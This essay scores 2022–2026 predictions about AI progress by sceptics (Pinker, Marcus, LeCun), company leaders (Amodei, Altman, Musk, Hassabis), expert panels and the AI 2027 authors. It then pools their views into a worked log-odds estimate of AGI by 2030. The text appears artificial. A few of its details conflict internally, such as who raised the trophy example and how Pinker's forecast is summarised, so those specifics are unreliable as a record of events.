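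Forecasts that come true late should get their own grade, because someone who predicted 2025 for an event that happened in 2026 understood more than someone who said it would never happen. But if AI keeps improving, nearly every prediction that it will do something will eventually come true, so there has to be a limit on how late a forecast can be. A workable limit is three times the period the forecaster allowed. A six-month forecast that missed its deadline would then count as late if it came true within 18 months of being made, and as wrong after that.

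### Forecasts that can only lose

Even a scorer who follows these rules will be biased against sceptics while many forecasts are still open, because a claim that AI will never do something can be proved false but never confirmed. If a sceptic lists 20 things that language models will never do, and the models have done five of them by 2026, the scorer will count five settled claims, all of them wrong, although the sceptic may be right about the other 15.

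Sceptics' successes also tend to go unrecorded. Everyone who doubted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was right, but few published a forecast that anyone could grade.

Forecasts of a number have a similar problem before their deadline. Suppose ten people each predict a different AI score on a test for the end of 2026, and the final score will be above five of the predictions and below the other five. By October, AI may already have passed four of them, but nobody can say until December that any prediction was too high. A count in October would therefore find four predictions too low and none too high, even though equal numbers will turn out too low and too high.

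### What the sceptics got wrong

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would keep getting more intelligent. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Pinker's record in an open letter. In 2022 the two men took part in a debate with Marcus, who had noticed that GPT-3 could not give the total when someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly, so Pinker's guess was wrong.

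A year later Pinker pointed out that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." That prediction is harder to grade because he didn't say how he would measure improvement. The length of task that AI can complete has grown exponentially since then, but exam scores can't grow that way for long because they stop at 100%. Alexander was also choosing quotations to embarrass an opponent, so we can't use them to estimate how often Pinker is right, even though he did make these mistakes.

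Marcus's clearest mistake concerns mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a forecast about AI's progress in the subject, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw that progress. In September 2026 an OpenAI model apparently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. Since then Claude and an Anthropic mathematician have proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Anthropic has cut the computer-checkable version of that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #196*. Marcus's dismissal therefore looks wrong. Whether Schmidt also got the timing right depends on the exact wording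 of his forecast, which Todd doesn't quote.

The ten criteria for AGI that Marcus drew up with Brundage are a better test than a two-word remark, since anyone can check a new system against them. Marcus counts one or two as met. He has a stake in the answer, so a neutral judge should check his count, but even a generous judge would probably find several unmet.

LeCun seldom gives dates. AI Forecast Ledger lists one claim of his from 2024, that human-level AI was about a decade away, and marks it as pending. His claim that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions has no deadline. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against it only in small closed worlds.

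### What the sceptics got right

Sceptics have said for years that language models state falsehoods with confidence and that larger models would not fix this. They had a good case at least until the end of 2025. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes a knowledge test on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 88%.

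That rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of responding that it didn't know. Gemini gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions (0.46 × 0.88). Claude Opus 4.5 got fewer right, 43%, but its rate was 58%, so it gave wrong answers to about 33% of all the questions. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures show how long the problem lasted but not how bad it is today.

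People also learn from experience in a way that AI so far does not. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence of such learning in a test designed to detect it. Epoch AI also had models spend weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and the best model scored 56%. That result would have astonished most sceptics of 2022, but an employer would be unlikely to let that model work unsupervised.

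The sceptics' strongest point concerns the economy. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes it more puzzling to him that growth, job losses and upheaval in daily life have not followed. One possible reason is that AI does much worse on messy work than on tests, as the data on real research tasks in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggest.

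Sceptics have been good at finding weaknesses in AI models but poor at predicting how long each would last. The next model solved the trophy problem, but models kept stating falsehoods confidently for several generations.

### Amodei on code and on AGI

In March 2025 Amodei said he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might write essentially all code within 12 months. He didn't say whose code he meant. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably took him to mean Anthropic's own code, and concluded that the forecast had probably failed even there.

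Anthropic's later figures don't quite agree. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding product, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of its code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). But in June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code the company merged in May at over 80%. If the share had been above 90%, the company would presumably have said so. Amodei told an audience in Davos that Anthropic's engineers let Claude write the code and then edit it, so the difference may come from whether edited code is counted as AI's work.

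Fourteen months after Amodei's forecast, Anthropic's most careful figure for its own code was still only "over 80%". He missed his deadline, so the forecast was late at best. He was further off for the world's code as a whole, and AI Forecast Ledger marks the claim as missed.

His next forecast about programming came in January, when he said that the industry "might be 6 to 12 months away" from a model that "may" do everything software engineers do, according to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026). That period ends in January 2027. METR found in November that Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant, so he will probably miss this deadline too, though he could deny having made a forecast because he said "might" and "may".

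Anthropic has also forecast something close to AGI. In advice to the US government in March 2025, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and defined this as matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. According to a reader's comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, the 2025 article that Todd's review revisits, Amodei said in 2023 that something that sounded much like AGI was two to three years away. That period ended in mid-2026, so his date slipped by nearly a year in less than two years. When someone in Davos reminded him of the current forecast, he said, "I don't think it'll turn out to be that far off." AI may have reached the level Anthropic described in mathematics, but the forecast was for most disciplines.

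### Altman on agents and jobs, Musk on superintelligence

Altman predicted that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. Observer reports that agents made enormous progress in programming and research, but that consumers showed little interest in OpenAI's browser agent and a checkout service OpenAI tested with Walmart disappointed. Altman's prediction was arguably right for programmers, but for almost nobody else.

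Altman was wrong about jobs, and he has admitted it. In June 2025 he warned that entire categories of jobs could vanish. By May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong", because AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. The Decoder notes that the Yale Budget Lab, which studies economic policy, had found no major shifts in the jobs most exposed to AI. The admission hurts Altman less than it seems to, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares and a product that destroys jobs is hard to advertise. Amodei changed his tone in the same weeks, and now describes automation as a way for each worker to do ten times as much.

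Musk forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In June 2026 he said that AI smarter than people in every way was "probably not more than a year or two away" (NDTV, *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways*), so by his own account the earlier forecast had failed. Five months later he declared that superintelligence had arrived. Someone who keeps announcing an event will eventually be right, but such a predictable announcement gives the reader almost no information.

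### Hassabis's changing date

Hassabis has moved his date in the other direction. Tom's Guide reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could still be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, possibly sooner, and later that year he gave 2028 or 2029. In less than a year, the middle of his range moved four and a half years earlier, from mid-2033 to about the end of 2028.

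A scorer has to grade each of these forecasts separately. Only the latest would be right if AGI arrived in 2029, and only the one from December 2025 would be right if it arrived in 2032. Letting Hassabis choose between them afterwards would give him credit for any date from 2028 to 2035.

Hassabis has revised his date twice, both times to an earlier one, and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." If he expects that to continue, his date is still too late by his own reasoning. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next month has a reason to move it today. But two revisions go in the same direction half the time by chance. He also acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AI seriously, so some of the change may be in how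 he talks rather than in what he believes.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose estimate of AGI by 2050 appeared earlier, also regularly answers questions with nearer deadlines. Its members include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders predict. Near-term results can therefore be used to compare the two groups' accuracy.

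Reports of one of those results differ. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%, about five years ahead of the panel's forecast. Todd puts the figure at 53% by the end of 2025. The 33% figure is safer because the Forecasting Research Institute wrote the question and says it will resolve at 33% or more. Todd's figure might come from easier problems, since *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, reports that the best model of its time solved 53% of the medium problems and 0% of the hard ones. The match could also be a coincidence.

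The 33% is itself uncertain because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the four previous leading models had solved one each. Five successes in 15 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 58%. The panel's 14% falls just outside that interval, but the best of many models on so few problems has probably had some luck.

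The panel underestimated progress on FrontierMath by too much for luck to explain. Todd, a panel member, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Most forecasters also expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with an 80% success rate on METR's tests by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had forecast six hours by then, with a range of about five to nine, and considers himself on track. But if the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it will rise from three hours in April to 12 in December, so even Todd's forecast may be too low.

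The panel's median hides large differences between its members' forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out which members were most accurate and what those members believe about other topics. That would be a better use of the panel than dismissing it because its median forecast was too slow.

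People who work with the measurements have made the same mistake. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that by December AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. In early March, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so her forecast may have been better than she thought.

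### The survey on unsolved mathematics

In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. If the recent proofs hold up, AI solved such a problem about 28 years before the median forecast.

A median year is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, so a surprise in 2026 doesn't strictly contradict it. The size of the surprise depends on what chance the researchers gave to the first two years. If the chance is the same each year and reaches 50% after 29.5 years, it is

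1 − 0.5^(1/29.5) = 2.3% a year,

or just under 5% over two years. Most respondents probably thought the early years less likely than the later ones, which makes the true figure lower still.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better on a similar question. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6% a year. Part of the difference is that the panel's condition was easier to meet. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly counts as substantial help, even if the mathematician did much of the work. Todd, who criticises both groups, himself gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

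An earlier survey by the same organisation proved much more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 352 AI researchers' 2016 forecasts of when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years on, some milestones had come sooner than the researchers expected and others later, and the overall verdict was "just right". AI was writing school essays by then, but it could not yet fold laundry or beat people at Angry Birds. Surveys of researchers therefore don't always underestimate the pace of progress.

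### AI 2027 and its authors' own grades

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the many numerical predictions in their *AI 2027* with events. They concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. The February estimate depended on the method of averaging. The mean over individual predictions was already 75% and the median 84%, while averages over categories of predictions gave 58 to 66%. They preferred the lower figures, although the higher ones would have made their predictions look more accurate.

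The scenario, published in April 2025, describes a rise from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise would start after about 32 months and end after about 51, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, as Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate. At 75%, it would start after about 28 months and end after about 44, running from August 2027 to December 2028. Both calculations assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay the dates, and more help from AI in research, which would bring them forward.

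Observer reports that after the February review the AI Futures Project moved its likely date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. By November it expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. These are different milestones, but the group has moved its dates both earlier and later as evidence came in.

The scenario was too slow on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd also points out that the scenario describes the course of events its authors considered most likely. Delays can be much longer than accelerations, so the most likely date tends to come before the median, and progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is a smaller error than it first appears.

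### The tally

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by late November 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker, 2022 | larger models will still fail simple sums | GPT-4 passed | wrong |
| Pinker, 2023 | AI will not improve exponentially | it did on task length; he named no measure | wrong on one measure |
| Marcus | Schmidt's forecast on mathematics is "pure fantasy" | proofs of two famous problems | wrong if the proofs hold |
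| LeCun, 2024 | human-level AI about a decade away | not due | open |
| LeCun, 2026 | language models cannot predict consequences | Astra did in simple games | partly wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | missed; late at best |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do all software engineering in 6 to 12 months | people still direct the work | open until January |
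| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI at Nobel level in most fields by early 2027 | perhaps in mathematics | open |
| Altman | agents join the workforce in 2025 | in programming, hardly elsewhere | partly right |
| Altman, 2025 | AI soon eliminates many entry-level office jobs | far fewer losses than he expected | wrong so far |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | "a year or two away" in June 2026 | wrong |
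| Hassabis, December 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | now says two to three | open |
| Expert panel | 14% on hard programming problems in 2026 | at least 33% | too slow |
| Most forecasters | three-hour tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026 | reached in April | too slow |
| AI Impacts survey | important unsolved mathematics by about 2054 | probably 2026 | far too slow |
| *AI 2027* | superintelligence in the course of 2027 | about 75% of the predicted pace | too fast |

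Adding up the grades by group would be a mistake, because a forecaster who makes only safe predictions gets no failing grades. The direction of the errors is more useful. The sceptics' clear mistakes were all predictions that AI would fail to do something, while the company leaders' were about how soon something would happen.

### Todd's review

Todd concludes that in the 18 months to October 2026, AI progressed faster than almost everyone expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, but only slightly. He thinks someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

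He also cites evidence other than test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. He includes his own mistakes, such as not seeing that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

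On five of the questions Todd reports (FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, task length, revenue and work tasks), AI did better than the typical forecast. If forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, and the questions were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. But Alexander cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI's test scores. If the errors on the five questions have a correlation of 0.8, the five results provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones (5 / 4.2).

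He says the surprise arose because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, and he and others often guessed halfway between the two. The faster progress continued, so anyone who had bet on it did well on most of the questions, whether they had a good reason or always expect rapid progress. Telling these two groups apart would take another 18 months in which the trend changed.

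Median forecasts for 2025 in the AI Digest survey were close to the actual results on most tests, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Some enthusiasts expected far too much. *2025 in AI predictions* records one who forecast a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but the best model it lists scored 37.2%. Superforecasters don't always expect the slowest progress. They predicted that AI would beat superforecasters' record on a standard forecasting test in 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* explains that many of them thought the test favoured AI and that winning it would mean little.

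The date of the review creates a further bias. In October, forecasts for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low but not yet too high. For example, Todd suspects his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies was too optimistic, but nobody could count it as a miss until December. This bias hardly affects the FrontierMath result, because AI was so far ahead that waiting could not have changed the verdict.

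His finding also holds better for AI's abilities than for its effects. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and they were right. An older analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on tests and overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. AI companies' revenue has since been an exception, but it measures what customers pay for AI, which can rise long before the wider economy changes. Someone deciding whether to retrain should therefore give little weight to the panel's failure on FrontierMath.

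The verdict that company leaders were only slightly too fast is the least secure part, because the error in a missed forecast keeps growing until the predicted event happens. Musk's deadline passed 11 months ago, so his forecast looks 11 months too early. If AI smarter than any human arrives in 2040, his forecast will have been 15 years too early, which no review written in 2026 could have shown. Amodei's forecast about code fits Todd's rule fairly well. The leaders' warnings about jobs don't fit it yet, and most of their AGI forecasts are not due.

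The rule can be applied to those forecasts in two ways, and the evidence can't settle which is right. "Six to 18 months" could mean that leaders are up to a year late, or that events take up to three times as long as leaders say. Both readings give the same result for a six-month forecast, but they differ for longer ones. Counted from autumn 2026, Hassabis's two to three years becomes 2028 to 2030 with a delay of up to a year, or 2028 to 2035 if events take up to three times as long.

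## A worked assessment, from statement to probability

By autumn 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, while LeCun had said in February that it was still years away and that language models would not achieve it. To turn these positions into a single probability of AGI by the end of 2030, a reader can adjust for shared errors, a tendency to predict AGI too early, and track records, one at a time. The inputs below are illustrative, but each comes with a reason, and a reader with a better reason can change the number.

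### The claim and the starting figures

The assessment has to start with a definition of AGI that is precise enough to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system on the market that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

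Neither Hassabis nor LeCun was talking about AGI in exactly this sense. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Hassabis at Davos in January, where he included physical skill and the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso in AGI. LeCun's doubts are also largely about the physical world. He told his Indian audience that no robot can yet do what a cat can, but Hindustan Times also quotes him calling language models strong in code, maths and law. Both men might therefore give AGI in this narrower sense a higher probability than AGI as they define it.

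The ten industry forecasters start at 70%. Hassabis's dates imply a probability above one half by the end of 2029, and a somewhat higher one by the end of 2030. Kanchwala notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by January 2028. Other statements suggest a lower figure. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI "within the decade". He also said it was five to ten years away, so he may have meant within ten years rather than by the end of 2030.

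LeCun's starting probability of 5% is a guess. The closest he has come to giving a figure is a remark that Brown University (2026) reported in April. He said that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. Five years from then is the spring of 2031, so taken literally the remark rules out human-level AI by the end of 2030. The 5% allows for some overstatement and for the narrower definition.

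### From 62% to 29%

Each step takes a weighted average of log-odds:

pooled log-odds = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where L is a forecaster's log-odds and w is the forecaster's weight. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this logarithmic pooling. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains why it makes sense. If a forecaster starts at 50% and updates correctly on separate pieces of evidence, each piece adds its strength to the log-odds. Averaging several people's log-odds therefore averages the amount of evidence they have. The log-odds needed here are +0.847 for 70%, 0 for 50%, −1.099 for 25% and −2.944 for 5%.

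Counting all eleven forecasters equally gives the same result as before:

(10 × 0.847 − 2.944) / 11 = 0.503, or 62%.

The ten share much of their evidence, so their errors again get an assumed correlation of 0.6, which makes the ten worth 1.56 independent opinions:

(1.56 × 0.847 − 2.944) / 2.56 = −0.632, or 35%.

Company leaders have also tended to name dates that were too early. Lowering their figure from 70% to 50% allows for this. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, the change amounts to assuming that AGI takes 1.74 times as long as they expect, which is well inside Todd's range of one to three times. Their log-odds become zero:

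(1.56 × 0 − 2.944) / 2.56 = −1.149, or 24%.

LeCun has a record too. He has rarely given dates that anyone can score, and Astra's results on simple games count against one of his claims about language models. Halving his weight treats the variance of his errors as twice that of a single industry forecaster:

(0 − 0.5 × 2.944) / 2.06 = −0.714, or 33%.

The last input is a panel of forecasters who mostly do not sell AI, at 25% and with a weight of 2:

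(0 − 0.5 × 2.944 − 2 × 1.099) / 4.06 = −0.903, or 29%.

The panel's 25% needs more explanation than the other inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 if it arrives at all. Multiplying these gives about a 20% chance by 2039. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 7% by the end of 2030. The same method applied to Metaculus's July median of October 2032 gives 39%, although its question includes a robotics task. The average of 7% and 39% is 23%.

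One reason to go slightly higher is that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has underestimated progress on AI tests. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier comparison, which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. In it, the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated on AI benchmarks, and a group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. The weight of 2 is the maximum for a panel of any size whose members' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

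### What LeCun's statement is worth

Taking LeCun out of the final pool leaves

(0 − 2 × 1.099) / 3.56 = −0.617, or 35%.

His statement therefore has an epistemic weight of about minus 6 percentage points. In the naive pool it was minus 8. The adjustments cut the answer by more than half and left his influence almost where it started, although it varied widely in between:

| Pool | With LeCun | Without him | Weight of his statement |
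|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven equal | 62% | 70% | −8 points |
| The ten count as 1.56 | 35% | 70% | −35 points |
| Their figure lowered to 50% | 24% | 50% | −26 points |
| LeCun's weight halved | 33% | 50% | −17 points |
| Panel added | 29% | 35% | −6 points |

His influence is greatest when he is the only person in the pool from outside the industry. Once the panel joins, other people supply most of the doubt that he alone had supplied. His share of the total weight is larger at the end (12%) than at the beginning (9%), but removing him changes the estimate less because the rest of the pool has moved closer to him.

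The 6 points measure how much his position should shift the estimate of someone new to it. Some panel members have presumably read his arguments already. If so, the pooled forecast still reflects some of his influence even without his own forecast.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value used | Values tried | AGI by end of 2030 | Weight of LeCun's statement |
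|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of industry errors | 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 35% / 27% | −5 / −6 |
| Industry figure after correction | 50% | 70% / 33% | 36% / 24% | −8 / −5 |
| LeCun's weight | 0.5 | 0 / 1 | 35% / 24% | 0 / −11 |
| LeCun's figure | 5% | 1% / 30% | 25% / 34% | −10 / −1 |
| Panel's figure | 25% | 7% / 39% | 16% / 36% | −3 / −8 |

The panel's figure affects the final probability most, moving it by 20 points, because the panel holds almost half the total weight and the two real panels behind the figure gave very different estimates. Only the panel with the lower estimate used the definition adopted here. A reader who insists on that definition, and doesn't adjust for the panel's record of predicting slower progress than occurred, would therefore get 16% rather than 29%.

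The correlation among industry forecasters now matters least, although it produced the biggest drop in the step-by-step calculation. Its effect depends on how far the industry's figure is from everyone else's. When the industry's figure was 70% and the only other forecast was the dissenter's 5%, counting the ten forecasters as ten opinions rather than fewer than two changed the result a lot. It changes the result much less now that the industry's figure is 50% and the pool includes a panel. A reader who has independent forecasts to add therefore does not need to know the correlation precisely.

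For the narrower question of what LeCun's statement is worth, his own figure and weight matter most, and LeCun supplied neither of them.

### Reading a number into a statement

The table tries 30% for LeCun because some of his earlier statements allow it. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* reports his view that human-level AI may be at least a decade off, and he made a similar claim in 2024. If he had meant a 50% chance by 2034, an equal chance each year from now would give about 30% by the end of 2030. That 50% is too high given the words "at least", and his remark to Brown University suggests a probability of almost zero. His public statements can therefore support a weight anywhere from minus 10 points to minus 1.

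Low figures need particular care because extreme forecasts strongly influence a log-odds average. In LeCun's case, lowering the guess from 5% to 1% reduces the final answer by four points, while raising it by the same amount, to 9%, adds less than two. A reader who turns emphatic language into a tiny probability therefore gives the speaker extra influence just for being emphatic.

Published numbers can also misstate what experts predicted. In its first report on the expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute presented 23% as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked them what share of the panel would later judge that this had happened. An expert who expects 23% of the panel to pick a scenario may think the scenario itself is much less likely than that. A blogger called titotal explained the error, and the institute corrected its text.

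### Counting the same fault twice

People who expect AGI soon tend to join AI companies. The correlation of 0.6 already accounts for this, so a reader who also lowered their figure for that reason would be counting it twice.

The correction from 70% to 50% is based on missed deadlines, which already reflect any bias from wishful thinking, publicity or owning shares. Lowering the estimate further to 40% because the leaders own shares counts that bias twice and reduces the final answer from 29% to 26%.

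A less obvious overlap is that the Forecasting Research Institute includes industry leaders among its panelists, so a few company views may be counted twice. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. A cautious reader could therefore lower the panel's weight from 2 to 1. This raises the answer only to 30%, because the panel's figure is close to the result from the other sources alone.

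*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) points out that a reader who adds log-odds instead of averaging them can also count a shared starting point twice. Suppose two forecasters both started at 20% and each reached 40% on separate evidence. The right combined answer is 64%, but adding their log-odds gives 31%, lower than either forecast, because the sum includes their starting point twice. Averaging avoids this mistake, but readers who formed their own prior opinion from company announcements count those announcements again when they add that opinion to the pool.

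### Correcting one side only

The calculation corrects the companies' forecasts, so it should apply the same checks to LeCun's. Investors including Nvidia valued his company at $3.5 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). His financial interest in the company bears more on the method than on the date, so the calculation makes no separate deduction for it. A reader who corrected the industry's forecasts but left LeCun's at 5% with full weight would get 24%.

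The calculation still treats the two sides inconsistently, because it moves the industry's figure but cuts LeCun's weight. Moving the figure makes sense when someone's errors usually go in one direction, and cutting the weight makes sense when they are large but unpredictable. The sceptics' clear errors have mostly gone in one direction, since they expected AI to fail at things it then did. Moving LeCun's log-odds up by as much as the industry's went down turns his 5% into 11%. With his full weight restored, his statement lowers the final answer by 7 points, to 28%. The inconsistency does no harm here, though it could with other numbers.

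The rule about shared errors applies to sceptics as well. Marcus said in the spring that AGI, by Hassabis's strict definition, would not come this decade. Suppose he is also assigned a 5% probability and half weight, and his errors have a correlation of 0.6 with LeCun's. Together they carry 1.25 times the weight of one, and the final probability falls by about one percentage point.

### Tuning, and how professionals guard against it

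None of the values in the sensitivity table is absurd, yet choosing all the ones that raise the answer gives 59%, and choosing all the ones that lower it gives 7%. Someone who adjusts the values while watching the result can reach almost any answer in that range and still have a reason for each step. The best protection is to write down every input and the reason for it before calculating, and afterwards to change an input only for a reason that would have applied whichever way the answer moved.

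There are formal procedures for combining expert opinions. The European Food Safety Authority often has to judge risks on which there is little data, and its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) sets out how to use experts in those cases. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) lists the guidance's three main methods. In the Sheffield method, experts discuss the question and agree on a distribution. Cooke's method weights experts by their scores on test questions. In the Delphi method, experts answer individually, see feedback and answer again, and the analyst weights them equally. All three methods collect probability distributions from the experts, concentrate on the quantities that matter most, have reviewers check the main decisions and document the whole process.

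The calculation for LeCun shares some of this. It records each step, and the sensitivity table shows that further effort should go into the panel's figure. It also draws on more than one person's view. An overview of the field by French and co-authors criticises the common habit of asking a single expert, which is what a reader does by simply adopting LeCun's view or Hassabis's.

But it falls short because no analyst has asked LeCun for a probability, and the weights come from the reader's judgement rather than from test questions. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how to weight AI researchers against trained forecasters on AGI. They also cite an analysis of 95 past AI timelines in which expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. A reader who finds the unequal weights too subjective can reasonably weight the groups equally. With industry at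 50%, LeCun at 5% and the panel at 25%, the geometric mean of the odds then gives a probability of 21%.

### When the dissenter expects AGI sooner

The same steps work when the dissenter expects AGI sooner than the others. Suppose ten academics each put AGI by the end of 2030 at 10%, and one AI company employee says 80%. Weighting all eleven forecasts equally gives 13%. If the academics' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the estimate rises to 31%. Raising the academics' figure to 20%, because recent surveys of researchers have underestimated the pace of progress, brings the estimate to 42%. The employee belongs to a group whose forecasts tend to be too early, and lowering 80% to 63% (the same shift in log-odds that LeCun and the industry received) reduces the estimate to 35%. Without the employee it would be 20%, so the employee's statement raises it by 15 points.

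Some of the judgements behind these numbers change if the early dissenter works inside a company. The employee may have seen systems that the academics have not, which is a good reason to give the forecast extra weight if others can confirm at least part of what the employee saw. The employee's financial interest also favours the forecast, while LeCun's does not clearly favour his. Independence needs checking again too, because if the pool already contains several company leaders, the employee probably shares their errors and should be counted as part of their group rather than separately.

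Forecasts with earlier dates can also be checked sooner. A prediction of 2028 can be tested in little more than two years, while "not for decades" can go unrefuted for most of a career. A reader who is unsure how much weight to give a dissenter with an early date can therefore start with a low weight and revise it soon, provided the dissenter names something that should happen before that date.

### Believing 29% and preparing anyway

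A probability of 29% means that AGI by the end of 2030 is more likely not to happen than to happen. It doesn't follow that anyone should plan as if it won't. Suppose a preparation costs C and prevents a loss of L if AGI arrives by then, but is useless otherwise. With a probability p, it is worth its cost when

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

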